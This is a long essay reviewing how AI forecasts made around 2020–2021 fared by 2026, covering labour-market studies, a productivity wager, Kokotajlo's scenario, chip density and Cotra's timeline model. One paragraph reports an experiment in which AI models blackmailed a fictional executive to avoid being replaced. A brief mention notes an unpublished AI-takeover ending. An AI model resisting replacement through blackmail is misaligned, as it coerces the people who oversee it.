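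For software, the results depend on what is measured. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment, the results suggested a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because developers had begun to withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

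By 2026 the volume of code had risen sharply. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because developers who are ordered to produce more changes can also split their work into smaller ones.

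In work described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still had to decide what to build, check it and find users, much as the Codex researchers expected in 2021. This helps explain why the number of people paid to produce software has changed so little even though there is so much more code.

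### Who lost work

A rise in productivity has no fixed effect on employment. If each call-centre agent handles 15% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs 13% fewer agents. If better service brings in 15% more calls, it needs as many agents as before.

In call centres, demand has stopped keeping up with productivity. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. Its timing fits the spread of chatbots, but companies were also moving work abroad. In the Philippines, the industry's association says firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. A global fall of 5% in under three years is a real loss, but it is much smaller than the gain in each agent's productivity.

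Young workers are the most disputed case. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records covering millions of workers up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. They remained when the researchers left out technology firms, so interest rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

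Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern in the résumés and job advertisements of 285,000 American firms. After a firm advertised for someone to bring AI into its work, its junior employment fell relative to other firms, through slower hiring rather than dismissals. This is the weaker of the two studies because firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having overhired in 2021.

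Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the researchers ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale likewise found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before the release.

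The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, the whole occupation shrinks by only about 1%, too little for most national statistics to detect. The Danish data also stop in 2024, before agents could work unaided for hours, and Danish workers have strong collective agreements. On the evidence so far, AI has made some office jobs harder to enter but has pushed few people out of them. None of the 2020 and 2021 forecasts described above distinguished between these effects.

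### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon wager

If AI makes workers more productive, national output per hour should eventually rise. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, bet Robert Gordon, a historian of growth, that it would. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by one of his colleagues, Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth outside farming averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

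Brynjolfsson expected productivity growth to start slowly and then surge, because firms must first reorganise around a new technology. Gordon thought the slowdown since the early 2000s was permanent. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), he accepted that the pandemic would help a little by pushing work online, but regarded fast growth as the historical exception.

Over the 39 quarters, 1.8% a year adds up to a rise of 19%. Output per hour rose sharply in 2020, partly because low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. It fell in 2022 as that effect reversed, then recovered. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports growth of 2.7% in 2024. By the end of 2025, growth had averaged about 2% a year since the start of the bet, so Brynjolfsson was slightly ahead and needed only about 1.5% a year from then on. According to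 Syverson (2026), that is roughly the growth rate of the 2010s, which Gordon considered slow and expected to continue.

Brynjolfsson has not claimed victory, and even if he wins, the wager is a poor test of AI's effect on productivity. It doesn't require AI to be the cause of the growth, and much of his lead built up before most firms had used a language model. Faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence, but the national average can't show that. For Gordon to win, productivity growth would have to be slower for the rest of the decade than it was in the 2010s.

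### Office work or manual work first

Before GPT-3, many people expected machines to replace drivers and factory workers first. The best-known ranking, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, gave truck drivers a 79% chance of being automatable. The ranking did better on the occupations in the table above. The three it rated most automatable have fallen furthest below the Bureau's path: customer service representatives (55%), programmers (48%) and translators (38%). It gave software developers and writers about 4% each.

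Forecasts of job losses made in 2020 and 2021 had already shifted towards office work. Employers in the Forum's survey put data entry clerks and secretaries among the jobs in decline, while construction labourers came twentieth in the ranking that Zahidi published. But the forecasters misjudged which office tasks AI would take on. They expected people to keep their advantage in reasoning, advising and communicating, which are now the main things people use chatbots for. The Bureau likewise expected fewer typists and legal secretaries but many more developers and translators.

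Altman predicted the order of changes best for the first decade. He expected AI to handle legal documents and medical advice first, then assembly-line work and perhaps companionship within ten years, and "almost everything", including new scientific discoveries, only in later decades. Office work did come before assembly-line work. But chatbots became companions at once, and models were proving new theorems before robots could do most factory jobs. Altman was still ranking tasks by how hard people find them, but discoveries in mathematics don't require physical work.

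The Bureau of Labor Statistics has only partly changed its outlook. It projects that from 2025 to 2035 employment will fall by 4.0% in office and administrative support and rise by 5.1% in construction, but also rise by 7.3% in computer and mathematical jobs. The previous year's edition projected that the number of software developers would grow by 15.8% in ten years. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the new figures, puts that growth at 10.2%.

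## 2026: a five-year story and a hardware forecast come due

The job forecasts each covered an occupation, a total or a wager. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, tried to describe the next five years of AI as a whole in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which included the failed prediction of a divided internet. The piece covered models, money, chips and even what chatbots would say about their own feelings.

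### Writing one year at a time

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in June 2021. Kokotajlo explained in *Vignettes workshop* (2021) that participants would write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and then revise their own. A critic might ask, for instance, why the American government did nothing at some point in the story.

Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote the most plausible 2023 that could follow, and continued this way to 2026. Working forwards makes it harder to choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, as most storytellers do. It also leads the writer to questions that a list of probabilities would not. Kokotajlo told Collier, for example, that he only thought to ask how chatbots would describe themselves once he had reached that part of the story.

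He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out more accurate.

The method didn't remove every inconsistency. In *What 2026 looks like*, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet by 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already". The costs are more consistent. At the 2020 price Finnveden used, the story's largest training run (5 × 10²⁵ operations) would cost about $210 million, and Kokotajlo wrote "hundreds of millions".

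### The main predictions

| Year | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Big laboratories have models that handle text and images, and tune them as chatbots | They had both, but ChatGPT handled only text | Mostly right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's sales reached a rate of $2 billion a year; GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train | Right |
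| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Meta disclosed 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 | Right |
| 2024 | Growth in chatbot use slows | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Broad American controls began in October 2022 | Right, but late |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | AI chips and their memory stayed scarce | Wrong |
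| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did well against people in 2022 | Three years late |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer, in "bureaucracies", before answering | Reasoning models and agents did this | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | More than a billion people use AI | Right, but low |
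| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | This is not a common use | Wrong |
| 2026 | AI products haven't accelerated GDP growth | No acceleration is visible | Right |

The revenue prediction was bold for 2021, but it covered only the cost of training a model. Companies also have to run the model, pay staff and train the next one. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

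Kokotajlo was less consistent about adoption. A day after publishing, he added an estimate that the world chatbot market was worth about $2 billion and would grow by around 30% a year. He predicted that it would grow faster. At 30%, it would have reached $7.4 billion in 2026, less than OpenAI took in during that quarter. But in his account of 2024, chatbot companies have already captured most of their likely users. He seems to have thought of chatbots as entertainment and assistants as a separate product that wouldn't work until 2026. ChatGPT was useful for homework, letters and code from the start, so it reached many more people.

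He used "bureaucracies" to mean groups of models, or copies of one model, that divide up a task. One might plan the work and call on another to do part of it, while a third checks the result. Developers now call these agent frameworks or scaffolds. He also described models writing "notes-to-self", which is chain of thought. In the story, the technique works badly in 2024, and models get distracted and drift into gibberish. OpenAI's o1 was doing much better by September 2024. In the story's 2025, running models for longer has replaced making them bigger as the fashionable way to improve them, which describes the real year well.

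He was wrong about how developers would get there. In the story, a system masters Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal, and this leads to assistants trained on more and more games. Cicero came three years sooner than the story's system but didn't lead to such assistants. Companies later trained agents on mathematics, programming and web research instead. Cicero had an advantage, because its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. Kokotajlo recalls that its developers thought people who knew might talk it into giving up its position.

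The game-playing companion failed because a model has to process a constant stream of images to follow most video games, which is expensive, and few customers would pay much extra for it. Kokotajlo told Collier he should have done more "napkin math". The ability was also slow to arrive. According to Planned Obsolescence, a Claude model first finished *Pokémon Red*, a children's game from the 1990s, in May 2026, and needed about 112,000 steps.

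Some smaller details came true. In the story's 2025, safety researchers set up situations in which a model could gain from treachery, but the results are too confusing to settle anything. Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, and people argued about what it meant. In the story, a researcher can also get models to explain that Islam is true, so alarming answers are weak evidence. Kokotajlo later tried this on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded after a lot of coaxing.

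He also expected chatbots to tell users about their own pains and pleasures, because the public would find denials boring. Companies did begin with denials, and some have since moved away from them. But he now thinks he gave too much weight to market pressure. Anthropic's Claude, for example, leaves the question of feelings open because its developers think a firm denial might be false.

### Nineteen right out of 35

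The most systematic grading so far is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marks each as right, partly right or wrong.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

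The last column is the sum of the yearly figures, because the totals printed in the post (19, 8 and 6) don't match them. The share marked right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last.

The score is 54% counting only the fully right predictions, or 80% counting the partially right ones as well. Spicer spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition, and some items, such as "The hype is building", could hardly have failed. Spicer also changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*.

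Readers disagreed even about single sentences. Spicer thought the prediction of fading hype and slower growth in chatbot use was one of the two that seemed furthest off, while another reader called it "completely on the money". The prediction about export controls can also be read in two ways. In his entry for 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that the US and China were in a "full-on chip battle now", which was true. Critics count this as two years late because he doesn't mention a chip battle in the earlier entries.

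The most generous verdict came from Scott Alexander (2025), who wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right", then listed three exceptions: export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. The list leaves out the chip factories and the growth in users. Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027* and was introducing it to readers, so it was useful to him for its lead author to have a strong record.

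Kokotajlo was more modest in his own review in early 2026. He told Collier that he had got lucky with the exact years. He admitted overestimating how quickly companies would build chip factories, but thought he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society. In late 2022 he had already conceded that the public models of that December were somewhat weaker than he had expected.

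None of these reviews covers the boldest part of the forecast, because Kokotajlo never published it. He said in a comment on the essay that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had stopped at 2026 because the takeover was difficult to write. The forecast's accuracy up to 2026 is some evidence for the trends he used, but much weaker evidence for what he thought they would lead to.

### What a trend-follower would have scored

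Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Correctness, scored from 0 to 2, averaged 1.43, and correctness multiplied by difficulty averaged 3.37. Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives about 2.4, the average difficulty weighted by correctness. On Spicer's scale, 2 means expert consensus and 3 means speculative but on trend, so much of the correctness score came from predictions a well-informed person could have made by extending existing trends.

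Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so making only the easy predictions would have raised the percentage right but made the forecast much less interesting.

The main predictions in the table can be roughly compared with those of an imaginary trend-follower in 2021. The trend-follower would probably have expected models that combined text and images, since OpenAI had released one in January 2021, and more export controls, since Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei. They would also have predicted continued growth in chatbot use and no jump in GDP. That makes four correct predictions out of twelve. Extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute at the Metaculus crowd's growth rate of 2.5 times a year gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for 2024, about a third of Meta's figure. The trend-follower would have had little reason to predict longer-running models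 or working assistants, and would probably have expected the chip shortage to end, as Kokotajlo did.

Kokotajlo got about six of the twelve right on a strict reading and nine on a lenient one. His advantage came mainly from the predictions for 2025 and 2026, which Spicer did his grading too early to include. He probably had less of an advantage over people inside the industry. He remembers acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the essay seemed about right.

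### Why an improbable story can be mostly accurate

If a story makes 35 independent predictions, each with a 75% chance of coming true, the chance that they all come true is about one in 24,000. Its author should still expect about 26 of them to come true. The sensible way to test a scenario is therefore to ask how much of it happens, not whether all of it does.

The predictions aren't actually independent, which can help or hurt. Kokotajlo described the story as flesh on a skeleton of trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. If those trends hold, most of the details can be wrong without affecting the rest. For example, he predicted that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly the work of an AI. He doesn't think this happened, but nothing else in the story depended on it. If one of the trends had broken, many predictions would have failed together.

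Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, similarly says that the later scenario's pace and general shape can be reasonable even if many of its concrete events are unlikely. But it is hard to decide which parts belong to the general shape, and after the fact a sympathetic reader can count every success as part of it and dismiss every failure as a detail. A scenario writer could prevent this by marking the most important predictions in advance and giving each a probability, which Kokotajlo didn't do in 2021.

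Detail can also mislead readers before the outcome is known. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than to a break in relations alone. The combination cannot be more likely, because every case of it includes a break in relations. Scenarios make events easier to imagine by giving them causes. Kokotajlo reasonably recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary probability forecasts, since he found that writing one could also show that a possibility was less plausible than it had seemed.

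### Veedrac's hardware forecast

Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He called this a myth and said that chip factories were only one case. A more detailed forecast from the same year helps test the point.

In late 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac disputed a common view that chips had almost stopped improving and that AI would soon stall as a result. The number of transistors that fit on a square millimetre had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, and Veedrac expected this to continue by default. Veedrac argued that physical limits were still far away, and that if transistors did stop shrinking, companies could stack circuits in layers or buy many more chips.

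Chip density fell behind the trend almost at once. According to Veedrac's review, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the densest chips on sale are only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of November 2020. Five years of the old trend would have made them four times as dense. The comparison is a little unfair, since the M1 was ahead of the trend and a new generation was about to appear. But in the industry's official roadmap, the date for wiring with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres has also slipped, from 2028 to 2033.

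The main obstacle was SRAM, the fast memory on the processor. When the chipmaker TSMC moved to a new generation of manufacturing, its SRAM cells stayed the same size, and the expected gain from the next generation was less than 20%. Veedrac had judged the general trend from total transistor counts and admits missing how much SRAM would matter.

On DRAM, the main memory of a computer, Veedrac made an error in the other direction. The 2021 essay described DRAM as no longer improving, but its density has kept doubling about every decade. Veedrac had also thought it almost inevitable that one of many experimental memories, such as one made of carbon nanotubes, would replace DRAM. Most of these projects have gone quiet. Nearly all new nanotechnologies fail, so having ten candidates helps less than it seems to, and Veedrac concludes that the most boring solution is usually the most likely.

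The essay's warning that memory would limit AI sooner than transistor density held up much better. In December 2026, Android Authority reported the market researcher IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. Kokotajlo had also predicted a new chip shortage for 2026, following one he wrongly expected to ease in 2024.

Jacob Cannell, a reader of the 2021 essay, gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times. Veedrac was more pessimistic. Claude, asked by Veedrac, estimated a gain of about 2.9 times after four years. The same rate would give about six times by the end of 2028, although Claude extrapolated to eight. Either would fall short of ten, but the comparison is imprecise because newer chips do more of their work with less precise numbers,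 which takes less energy.

Veedrac was most clearly right about money. The essay gave the example of somebody spending $10 billion to train a single model, and named Elon Musk as someone rich and interested enough to pay for huge AI projects. Veedrac's only comment on this prediction in the review is "Yeah." Musk founded xAI in 2023 and built one of the world's largest data centres. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year.

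### Errors about software and errors about factories

Kokotajlo made a forecast for 2025 that allows a direct comparison. He predicted that training a giant model would need a tenth of the compute it needed in 2020, and that compute would cost a tenth as much. He adapted these figures from Ajeya Cotra's estimates, assuming progress about 50% faster than she expected.

A passage by Scott Alexander, quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compares Cotra's estimates with what happened. Cotra originally estimated that the price of computing would improve twofold every 2.5 years, which was close. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates give the following gains.

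| Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Kokotajlo's forecast | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute needed, through better algorithms | 10 times | about 240 times |
| Cheaper compute | 10 times | about 4 times |
| Both together | 100 times | about 1,000 times |

He overshot on hardware by a factor of 2.5 and undershot on software by a factor of 24. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but even if algorithms had only doubled in efficiency each year, the gain would have been 32-fold, still three times his figure. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where progress turned out to be a poor guide to progress in language models.

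This pattern is partly due to how long each kind of improvement takes. A laboratory can test a new training method in weeks, and others can copy it soon after publication. A chip factory takes years to build and depends on machines that also take years to develop. Spicer counted seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Forecasters who expected demand to bring new supply were right about the investment but expected it to produce chips too soon.

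Slow progress in manufacturing held AI back much less than it would have if performance had depended only on transistor density. Designers devoted more of each chip to the multiplications that neural networks need and used less precise numbers, and companies connected far more chips together. Veedrac had expected AI performance to rise with density, but it rose so much faster than density that the review could not establish whether the claim was true.

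Kokotajlo's objection to Collier is therefore partly right, because forecasters didn't overestimate everything physical. Spending on data centres exceeded most expectations, and the story was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. In its account of 2023, they "don't seem to be happening anytime soon", a prediction Kokotajlo cited to Collier as evidence of restraint. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

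## Dates for human-level AI, as they look in 2026

Kokotajlo took the compute figures in his story from a much longer draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, on when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI. She wrote it between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it in September 2020, and it became the forecast that others compared theirs with. Her median was about 2050, whereas most people who publish such dates now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It is too early to tell which is closer, but Cotra calculated her date from separate estimates, and several of those can now be checked against measurements.

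### From brains to a date

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra wrote that she had worked mostly on the structure of the model. For each year, the model compares the compute needed to train a transformative system with the compute a rich developer could buy. The forecast date is the year when the developer could first buy enough.

Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from biology in six ways, which she called anchors. The table gives her median for each, assuming 2020 training methods.

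| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's work from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
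| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor starts from a common estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, only three times what GPT-3's training took. If that were enough for human-level AI, somebody could already have afforded to train it, so Cotra set her figure 10,000 times higher.

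The horizon is how long a system has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might get it only after a year, and all the computation in that year goes into a single training example. The long-horizon figure is therefore ten million times the short-horizon one for a network of the same size.

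Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, left the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and spending to grow until the size of the world economy limited it. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total gain from algorithms by 2100 at a hundredfold for the lowest anchors and 100,000-fold for the highest.

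The model produced a wide distribution, which Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarises as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also ran the model with cautious and aggressive settings. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the cautious settings gave a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while the aggressive settings gave a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036. Many forecasters today expect human-level AI even earlier than her aggressive median.

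### The input that failed

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* His comparison relies on John Crox, who had checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra came close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend, so in 2020 she had predicted most of the data centre boom. She did not account for companies also running their training for longer. Her serious error, which partly carried over into Kokotajlo's forecast for 2025, was to assume that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, when the measured factor was three.

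The image-recognition study behind Cotra's figure was by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the network that started the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, designs needed 44 times less, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra also had figures on a kind of scheduling and planning software, whose running time had halved every 13 months. Paul Christiano read an older study as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months in six other fields.

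Cotra then assumed slower algorithmic progress than most of this evidence suggested. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on those benchmarks, but couldn't work directly on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She acknowledged that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

A threefold yearly gain means the compute needed halves every seven and a half months, which is faster than any rate in her sources. This seems to be because those studies measured how little compute a new method needs to match an old result. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

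Christiano had noticed the same thing in chess. Someone who took modern chess software back to the 1995 computer championship could have won with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. Modern hardware would have made a far larger difference, more than a thousandfold. But software matters much more for playing as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs can't reach that level on any realistic machine. Cotra's forecast depended on how much software helps to reach new levels of performance, but her evidence was about how much it helps to match old ones.

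### What the error does to the date

Alexander writes that the model expected AI's effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The review also gives 3.6 as the measured yearly growth in physical compute. The measured figure fits the 10.7-fold total, since 3.6 times a threefold gain from algorithms is 10.8. The forecast figure is less certain, because Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023, and its original settings work out at about 2.5-fold a year.

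The difference matters less than the general effect. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At an annual growth factor of g, covering that distance takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
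| The same, with algorithms at the AlexNet study's rate | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| The same, with algorithms at the measured rate | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Everything as measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the number for algorithms therefore removes nine of the ten years between the second row and the last. The second row is earlier than Cotra's own median because she didn't assume constant growth. In her model, spending levels off, gains from algorithms reach their caps, and a tenth of the probability lies beyond all the anchors.

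The caps on algorithmic gains look worse than the growth rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra capped the gain from algorithms at a thousandfold by 2100. At the threefold yearly gain Epoch AI measured, developers would have reached that cap in a little over six years, by about 2026. Those measurements are for language models, and the gains might not carry over fully to whatever a transformative system needs. Algorithmic progress is also much harder to measure than a count of operations. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a well-known 2024 essay, separately found growth of about tenfold a year in effective compute "roughly supported", with individual models up to three times above or below the trend.

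The last row of the table isn't a forecast either, because growth at that pace can't go on for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring it to $2.5 trillion a year, which no company could pay.

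### The anchors themselves

An error in the compute requirement shifts the predicted date less than an error in the growth rate. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten delays the predicted date by less than two years. This is why Alexander could drop every anchor except the brain with a horizon of hours to days and find that the result barely changed. The choice of anchor still matters at the extremes, since moving from the short horizon to the long one adds more than twelve years. Alexander allows that the highest and lowest anchors may have cancelled out by luck.

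At the measured growth rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ around the end of 2024, counting the gains from algorithms since 2020, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. At the same rate, they should reach the short-horizon anchor in the autumn of 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor early in 2031. These dates have large margins of error, but they make it possible to test the anchors before 2050.

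Alexander considers the short horizon already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds and are approaching those that take a day, yet still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback while it learns, not the length of task it can finish. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, and can then work for hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons achieves more than Cotra expected. Her own revision in August 2022 also moved the date closer, to a median of about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

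### What the critics foresaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the report in a December 2021 essay that called such biological estimates "the trick that never works". Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that a brain's operation count is no more useful for forecasting than its power consumption in watts. He also objected to the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed at a steady rate. Extended backwards, Cotra's rates imply that researchers in 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level if they had 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. But nobody in 2006 knew how to train a network with many layers, so more computing power would have helped little.

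Yudkowsky concluded from this that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought. He reasoned that people would keep looking for better methods, and if the existing ones weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find new ones first. In Alexander's account, the closest Yudkowsky came to naming a date was a half-serious even chance on 2030.

The essay's other argument was Platt's law, a joke with some truth to it: every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fitted it exactly. Matthew Barnett analysed a collection of old forecasts and found that, excluding those for dates after 2100, the median put human-level AI 25 years away.

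Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report was a tool for thinking about timelines and had never been a complete forecast. He also thought that comparing it with older attempts did little to undermine it. He has turned out to be right about Platt's law, which has stopped working. Since 2022 the best-known forecasts, including Cotra's, have put human-level AI far less than thirty years away.

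Whether Yudkowsky's main argument held up depends on what counts as a new method. Alexander sees none so far. The scaling laws have mostly held, and the one visible bend, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, seems too small to explain an error of several orders of magnitude. One critic of Alexander's review replied that reasoning models are just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because developers can now improve a model by letting it work for longer as well as by making it bigger. Developers can do that, but reasoning models are still large neural networks trained on text, and the growth figures explain most of the shift in dates without them. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of that shift, but so far wrong about what would cause it.

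Nostalgebraist's criticism was more precise. They mainly argued that Cotra's whole model depended on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. Given enough decades, even an absurd requirement comes within reach. This objection hasn't mattered much, because the dates are now so close that the price trend needn't hold for nearly as long. But nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition and that Cotra admitted she had hardly studied the subject. They complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". A reader who followed up that aside in 2022 would have found the error responsible for most of the forecast's inaccuracy.

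### How much credit the report deserves

Alexander judges the model's premises "impressively correct" but its conclusion twenty years too late, because one or two numbers were wrong. He writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave a date of 2030, in line with current opinion.

The measured growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective operations, judging that models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That may be reasonable, but nobody had measured it, and an estimate of 0.25% would give a later date.

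A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, more harshly, that social pressure might have settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got algorithms right she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of dishonesty. As evidence, they cited her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as the general mood. Cotra had said that the revision came mostly from thinking and talking rather than from "events in the world". The commenter conceded that she had made it before ChatGPT, and so before most of the change in mood.

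Alexander replied that she'd had little room to adjust anything, because hers was the only study of its kind available. The reader answered that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date closer, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she'd had plenty of room to adjust other things.

Both points are fair, but by the arithmetic above, the first can explain only part of the error. If Cotra had not rounded down the AlexNet study's result, the simple calculation would have given 2038 instead of 2042. Caution on that input, whatever its motive, added about four years, and the rest of the error was already in the evidence.

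The requirement left forecasters much more freedom. Kokotajlo replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own at the time and got a median of about 2030. He called her report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. Yudkowsky asked years later what use a method is if it produces 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, and suspected that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The model did let Kokotajlo and Cotra identify which of their inputs differed, and later measurements showed which of those inputs was wrong.

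### A crowd's changing date

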